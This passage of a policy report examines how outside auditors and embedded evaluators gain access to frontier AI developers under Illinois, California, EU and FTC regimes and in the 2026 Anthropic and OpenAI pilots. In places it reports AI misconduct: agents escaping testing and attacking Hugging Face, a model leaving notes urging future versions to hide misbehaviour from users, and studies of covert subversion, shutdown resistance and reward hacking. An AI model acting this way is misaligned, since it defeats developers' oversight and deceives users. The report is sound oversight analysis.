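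The Code of Practice gives evaluators some access without a Commission order. Signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought of both, if these exist. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, if the evaluators follow certain security and disclosure rules.

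The Commission can hold a company that signs to its commitments, but signing doesn't give any particular evaluator a right of access. The company sets the criteria for selecting evaluators and chooses them itself. The access is also better suited to testing a model than to checking who approved it.

### Illinois's required audits

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must commission an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

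The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary to complete the audit", including unredacted versions of documents it has published. This gives the auditor a much better starting position than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion without the test logs, the developer would no longer be free to withhold them.

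Developers and auditors could disagree about what the wording covers. A developer might accept that the auditor needs the approval log but deny that the auditor needs a year of computing records. "Materials" also sounds like documents and data. An auditor could argue that the word includes a helpful-only model, but it would be harder to argue that it includes an interview with an engineer. The legal commentary doesn't mention a quick way to settle such disputes during an audit, so an auditor that is refused access may have to either report a scope limitation or withdraw from the audit.

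Two other parts of the law could affect what an audit reveals. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor has to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. This is sensible for model weights, but a developer could write rules strict enough to slow the audit down. Latham & Watkins says the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied". If an officer approved one model four days early, the company would have broken its promise, but the auditor might still conclude that it had substantially complied. Readers would learn of the early approval only if the auditor also reported individual failures.

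Developers must publish a report of the audit and keep the unredacted version for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. An investigator could therefore ask for the unredacted version long after the audit, which gives developers some reason not to redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't require an audit. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and send that office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. They may redact published documents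 to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the originals for five years.

If the invented commitment appeared in a framework published under SB 53, using a model internally before the officer's approval would break California law. Nobody outside the company would have a routine way to find out. An evaluator couldn't use SB 53 to demand the usage logs, and the attorney general would first need a reason to investigate.

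Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that, as of July, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act required independent audits. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws protect the public mainly by requiring developers to disclose information, and SB 53 also protects staff who report dangers.

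Later in 2026, California also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which grew out of proposals to regulate the people who check AI systems. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with certification voluntary for developers. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence. A register can help a developer's customers avoid unqualified or conflicted auditors, but auditors still need another law or a contract to give them a right to the developer's test logs.

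No federal law gives auditors such a right either. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, is still a bill. According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" and require large developers to hire them for audits. Under the Illinois system, the developer chooses its own auditor. Licensing could make this less of a problem, because an auditor that ignored missing evidence could lose its licence as well as its reputation.

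Six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The external auditor could be a team that searches the test logs or a firm that reads the company's policies once a year. The accord is nonbinding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes, so a company that chose the second kind of audit would face no legal penalty under it. An auditor that wanted more access would have to negotiate for it.

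### Investigations by the FTC and the states

Regulators can also use older consumer-protection laws to get records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, which could cover a company that tells customers it follows its safety framework when it doesn't. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony under oath. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and disobeying that order is contempt of court. The FTC must protect trade secrets it obtains this way.

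Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* refers to reports in late September 2026 of a growing FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders may not see the evidence unless the agency sues or settles. The FTC could therefore uncover a great deal without the public learning whether a company kept its promises.

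State attorneys general have similar powers. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) used the state's consumer-protection law to order OpenAI to appear with documents, records or responses about the July incident. Its subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include several related companies and their employees, officers and agents. Without that definition, a company with many legal entities could answer accurately for one of them while another held the relevant files.

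The California Attorney General's Office was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face when it served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to its announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) dates the subpoena to 30 September. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

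The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. No court has yet decided which account is right.

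If California's account is roughly accurate, the investigators OpenAI invited got more from the company than the state did with subpoenas. METR and Redwood Research had most of the relevant transcripts within about a month of the attack and had talked to OpenAI's researchers. The comparison is rough, because they were investigating only that attack, while the state wanted details of every incident the company knew about. A company has less to fear from an invited auditor, because it can redact the report and the auditor can't fine it. When a state investigates, the company's lawyers check each document for legal risk. Legal powers may eventually produce more complete evidence, but they can also make a company less forthcoming at the start.

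### Where the figure of 80 incidents came from

In the introduction to its complaint, California writes that OpenAI "recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office" that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the best-known number in the suit. The state doesn't say there whether it compelled the admission with a subpoena or whether OpenAI made it in a meeting or a voluntary letter.

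In the next paragraph of the complaint, the state describes the material it received as thin and partly public, which makes the subpoena a slightly less obvious source of the number. But the two passages are compatible, because one of the redacted communications could have contained the number, or OpenAI could have given it without the records behind it. The public evidence doesn't establish that the number came from compelled records. It does show that OpenAI told a state investigator something it hadn't told the public, since NPR reports that the number is higher than the company had disclosed publicly.

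Mills is wrong to call all of the incidents undisclosed, because OpenAI had disclosed some, including the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor would also want to know what counts as losing control, because eighty agents that each opened one forbidden web page would be much less worrying than eighty attacks on other companies. The state complains that OpenAI refused to provide those details.

Much of the rest of the suit relies on information that was already public. NPR reports that California drew on sources including OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint's figures for how many agents took part in the attack match those in METR's August report, which METR could write only because OpenAI gave it access. Some companies may become more reluctant to invite investigators, since a state can cite what the investigators publish. But voluntary access would be much less useful to the public if a regulator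 couldn't use the results.

Headwaters Wire reports that California also alleges OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A compliance auditor would check much the same thing. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, while a judge limits who sees trade secrets. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state as saying "far more is required" than OpenAI has provided so far. Getting more through a lawsuit could take years, and the companies could settle before much of the evidence becomes public.

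### Would a bare right to audit be enough?

If a law required an annual audit of the invented four-clause commitment but did not specify what access the auditor should get, the company would have to hire an auditor and give it some access, but could choose what to provide.

| Clause | What the auditor could probably establish | Access the law would need to define |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months | That dated reports exist | Original logs and computing records |
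| Refusals removed and enough effort | That the company describes such tests | The helpful-only model, full transcripts and a budget for new runs |
| Written approval after the results | That a signed approval exists | The file's edit history, the results sent to the officer and an interview |
| No internal use before approval | That the company denies any early use | A full list of checkpoints, permission records and usage logs |

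The company would have a strong motive to supply the approval and the dated reports, because even a friendly auditor could hardly find it compliant without them. For the clauses on effort and internal use, however, a company can offer a plausible description of its tests, or an honest denial from a manager who doesn't know what the engineers did, without giving the auditor any way to check either.

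An auditor could refuse to reach a conclusion until the developer gave it more access. This tactic works in financial auditing partly because investors and regulators punish a company whose auditor won't approve its accounts. An AI developer that faced no consequences for an inconclusive audit might accept one rather than hand over its usage logs.

A fixed list of records can become outdated because developers change their tools quickly. A law written in 2026 might name a kind of log that nobody keeps by 2029, and a company could then provide everything on the list and still withhold what mattered. The broad wording in Illinois avoids this problem but invites arguments, some of which the European list avoids. A law could combine the two approaches with a general duty to provide whatever the audit reasonably requires, always including at least staff interviews, original logs and a way to run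 the model.

Someone would still have to settle disputes during the audit. If an Illinois auditor asks for computing records in 2028 and the developer replies that they aren't "reasonably necessary", a court ruling in 2030 will come too late for the 2028 report.

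## Employee-level access: the promise and the 2026 pilots

The first audits under Illinois's law are due in 2028. Until then, outsiders mostly get whatever access companies choose to give them. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised that evaluators would work inside their companies with employee-level access, meaning they could see and ask roughly what a staff member doing similar work could. By the end of November, both companies had made agreements with evaluators, some much closer to the promise than others.

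### Which employee?

Employees of the same company can have very different access. At a hypothetical developer, a recruiter might have access to the staff directory and office chat, a product engineer to the code for one application, and a safety researcher to the results of most tests for dangerous capabilities. Perhaps a dozen people could copy the model weights. An auditor with the recruiter's permissions would have employee-level access but could check almost nothing. The phrase "employee-level access" therefore means little until the company specifies which employee's permissions the auditor will have, which systems they cover, and how long they will last.

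Even generous employee-level access may be too narrow for a compliance audit. A safety researcher who runs danger tests usually can't read the approving officer's email, the board's minutes or other teams' usage logs. To check all four clauses of the hypothetical commitment, an auditor would need records from several departments, which possibly no single employee can see. Internal auditors are a better comparison because they have unrestricted access under their professional standards.

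Employees also have knowledge that doesn't come with a login. Someone who has worked at the company for two years knows which dashboard is unreliable and whom to ask about a strange log, and hears over lunch that a launch went badly. To catch up, a newcomer with the same permissions would need months or colleagues who talk freely. The newcomer would also have a lot to read. Jacob Krell, the security executive who doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, told Global Security Mag that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". He expects a team that size to spend most of its effort keeping up, and to leave some things unreviewed.

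### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He pledged to let independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The same day, Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI in a post on X, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, but the post gave them nothing they could enforce. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control the oversight.

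Evaluators also wanted to work inside AI developers. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

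Apollo argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This seems right, since the agents were taking part in an internal test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many researchers, including Apollo's, also think external observers at OpenAI could have helped prevent it. That claim is more speculative, because OpenAI's own staff were already there and didn't prevent it. Outsiders would have needed to watch something the staff were not watching, or to react differently to what they saw.

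*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds that embedding can combine deeper access with stronger security controls. It recommends that developers begin with three subjects: how they monitor AI agents used internally, what security limits and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

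### What the evaluators asked for

In its open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum specifies more clearly than the companies' pledges did which employees' access evaluators should match. It asks for access equal to that of a company's "highly privileged employees", meaning the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. It also asks that evaluators be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one-on-one. It makes exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

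The letter's other conditions protect evaluators from the company they are examining:

- No frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise.
- Evaluators should have a direct line to the board. Redactions should be temporary, and only for reasons such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
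- Evaluators should have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

The letter calls for assessments of companies' models and their training, deployment and safeguard practices, so it would cover a compliance audit. But it calls for privileged access only "for the purposes of their evaluations". A company could agree to a very narrow evaluation, provide everything that evaluation needs, and claim to have met the condition. Evaluators therefore need to negotiate the scope of an evaluation as carefully as their access.

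The letter also asks for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's twelve members qualify. He describes them as closely tied to one another, to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a follow-up on 3 December, Bak-Coleman adds that the forum's AEF-1 standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

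David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address the complaint about shared donors and friends. Bak-Coleman's claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured" goes beyond his evidence, which shows connections but no altered findings. Evaluators could at least disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies so that readers can judge for themselves.

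In October, METR proposed a way to assess alignment at a developer, aiming to work out the worst plausible outcomes from its AI agents. Its central request, which Mother Jones quotes, is that outside experimenters should "ideally" be able to use the company's code and computing systems much as staff working on the same problems could. The request covers training code and the company's simulation tools. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example.

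METR's request specifies both the employee and the systems. An evaluator with the training code can read what the company rewarded a model for doing. With the infrastructure as well, the evaluator can recreate the situation in which an agent misbehaved, change one thing, and see whether the agent misbehaves again. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't do this because they had no way to query the main model. The word "ideally" suggests that this access is a goal rather than a condition for taking part. The proposal concerns research on models' behaviour, so a compliance auditor would still need the approval records.

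### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on the day the open letter appeared. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, its specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow Anthropic's decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff.

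Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", which is almost a definition of a compliance audit. But the specific work it lists for Accenture is testing models and safeguards. The September announcement was closer to a statement of intent than a set of terms. Anthropic acknowledges that many details are still being worked out, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

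Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic proposed such funding in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

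The two companies also already had a commercial relationship. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the product it will evaluate. It could lose business if its report frightened those clients, no matter who paid for the report. The open letter would rule out an evaluator with "other significant commercial business" of this kind, and US rules generally forbid financial auditors from running a joint business with a company they audit.

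Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, and it could staff a much bigger team than a non-profit could. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, though perhaps more dependent on the AI industry as a whole.

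Anthropic's October agreement with METR is more specific. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News, citing TechCrunch. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement could matter as much as the tools, because outside researchers still depend on staff being willing to explain things.

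METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and can request redactions only in narrow categories. METR can describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without the company's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, although SecureBio's own principles forbid developers to remove unfavourable results.

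### What deep access produced in November

Early in November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research.

This matters for compliance because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. That is one researcher's reading, and a compliance auditor would also have to establish what the policy required Anthropic to do next and whether it did so. Outsiders could hardly have made the comparison with public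 models alone, because part of the evidence came from models Anthropic had not released.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to thezvi, these included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore can't check an important part of METR's reasoning. The investigation lasted a few months, so it probably began before the October agreement. Later reports may show whether the agreement's narrower grounds for redaction make a difference.

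### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi points out.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
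| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Records | Relevant code and training data; test results; records from training and monitoring | Selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access" to internal systems |
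| Staff | Approved contacts; Apollo may suggest others | Approved researchers | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought | Relevant checkpoints from that run | Internals of OpenAI's models |
| Compute | OpenAI provides it | OpenAI pays for it | "Agreed" resources | Unclear |
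| Length | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear |
| Power to refuse access | OpenAI may withhold material on three listed grounds | OpenAI decides on extra requests | Access as agreed with OpenAI | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Unclear | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

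**Apollo Research.** In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The pilot follows this design, and Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

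OpenAI had reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can read what models wrote during training, along with the rewards they received, where these are available. Outsiders rarely see such records, but some questions can't be answered without them. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone who has seen the training data can tell whether the company trained the model to pass that test.

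The third claim is the hardest to confirm because, as with the invented ban on early internal use, it is a claim that something did not happen. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so it could find an attempt there but couldn't rule one out elsewhere. Apollo had asked for the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. It accepted less, but its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

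Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests of its models detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting errors in how a task is scored). It can use some of its own tools and tests for comparison. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

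Transluce can ask for more access as its work progresses. It has promised to report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This term is useful because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests, even though OpenAI makes the decision.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in such a model, these terms would let it tell OpenAI and the board's safety committee but not the public. Much of the reason for embedding evaluators is to examine what models do before release, and the ban keeps those findings private for any model that stays internal.

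METR's pilot covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.) METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Within the run, it can set its own priorities, search the transcripts, query the checkpoints and run experiments. A thorough search could show that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence about other runs.

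OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a broad survey. OpenAI and METR also preliminarily agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring system, broader than the one in July and August, but had not settled its scope.

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to watch training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This refusal is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's work is better understood as technical help than as an audit, because a team that helps repair a model is poorly placed to judge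 the repair.

Transluce's six-week pilot runs until about mid-January 2027, and Apollo had not given a starting date. There are no findings yet, so the debate has been about the pilots' terms.

### The critics and the replies

Many AI safety researchers thought the terms fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Most employees would find it hard to do their jobs if they could discuss the company's work only with approved colleagues and couldn't read their messages.

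Without staff interviews or Slack messages, an auditor can ask for "the March test results" only if it already knows a test took place in March. But Slack contains private conversations, legal advice and unrelated secrets, so a company has good reasons not to open all of it. It could still open the channels where staff discuss the models under assessment, with legal and personnel matters removed.

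OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. The table partly supports her, since few outsiders have seen a frontier developer's training records or rewards. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap between the pilots and the pledge, because Altman had set one himself.

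Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why auditors had to negotiate at all, given what Altman had promised. All three former employees see the pilots as a retreat from that promise. They know the company well and worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but their dismissal also gives them a personal reason to criticise OpenAI.

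Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors will examine and gave each of them different terms. Some variation is reasonable, because someone studying a model's internals needs different tools from someone reviewing test transcripts. Still, readers can't assume that one assessor's good terms extend to another. Transluce, for example, has the right to publish a list of refused requests, but METR might not.

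The auditors mostly agree with the critics about the facts. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level access and calls the pilot a first step. Apollo calls its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but considers the collaborations reasonable if they lead to better ones.

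An evaluator that accepts limited access lends the company credibility, which may reduce the pressure on the company to offer more. But if it refuses, it learns nothing and leaves the pilot to a less careful evaluator. Accepting seems defensible if the evaluator publishes the terms before it starts, as Transluce did, and is willing to refuse a second round on the same terms. Publishing the terms makes clear that the pilot does not provide employee-level access.

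The pilots also fall short of GovAI's recommendations. They cover alignment well and monitoring in part, but none clearly covers the security limits and permissions of the agents OpenAI uses internally. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots run for fixed periods, whereas GovAI recommends continuous assessment.

### The four-clause commitment

According to thezvi, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. To test this claim, the table shows what each assessor could establish about the four clauses of the invented commitment from the start of the report, if OpenAI had made it.

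| | Tests every six months | Refusals removed and enough effort | Written approval after the results | No internal use before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Some test dates, for agreed models and periods | Whether tests for subversion were too weak | Nothing | Possibly signs of early use in monitoring records |
| Transluce | That some alignment tests took place | Whether alignment tests were too weak | Nothing in the first pilot | Little, and nothing it could publish about an internal-only model |
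| METR | Some test dates, for one training run | Whether more effort brings out misbehaviour in that run | Nothing | Nothing |
| Goodfire | Nothing | Possibly signs of hidden behaviour | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the pilots could settle any clause of the invented commitment. The assessors could contribute most to the clause on effort, because three of them can run their own tests and compare the results with OpenAI's. If Transluce easily brought out deception that OpenAI's tests had missed, that would be good evidence that OpenAI's tests were too weak. But the assessors would be testing whether a model misbehaves, while the commitment concerns tests of what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon. None of the four announcements promises a helpful-only model.

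For the six-month schedule, the assessors might see dated transcripts, but not the full list of promised tests or the records for the whole period. Apollo's records of internal use could expose a breach of the fourth clause if they showed staff using a model on 3 March and somebody told Apollo that the approval came on 12 March. Apollo's terms don't give it access to the approval record itself.

OpenAI could reply that whether models secretly work against their developers is a more urgent question than whether an officer signed a form on time. That is arguably true, and OpenAI describes the pilots as a complement to its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. But the timing can matter a great deal if the officer was supposed to stop a dangerous model and approved it before the results came in. The approval log is also among a company's least secret records,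 so OpenAI would give up little confidentiality by adding it to one of the pilots.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model, which is the closest any of OpenAI's plans comes to covering the clause on approval. Whether the assessment could show that the clause is met depends on whether OpenAI provides approval records for particular models or only describes its usual procedure.

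METR is better placed at Anthropic. Its agreement covers the company's practices and incidents, and its tools resemble those of the company's risk assessment staff. Those staff presumably know when the danger tests took place and what the results were, so METR could probably check the clauses on testing and effort. It could also ask the officer about the approval. METR would still need a full list of checkpoints and their usage logs to check the ban on early internal use, and Anthropic's risk assessment teams may not have those.
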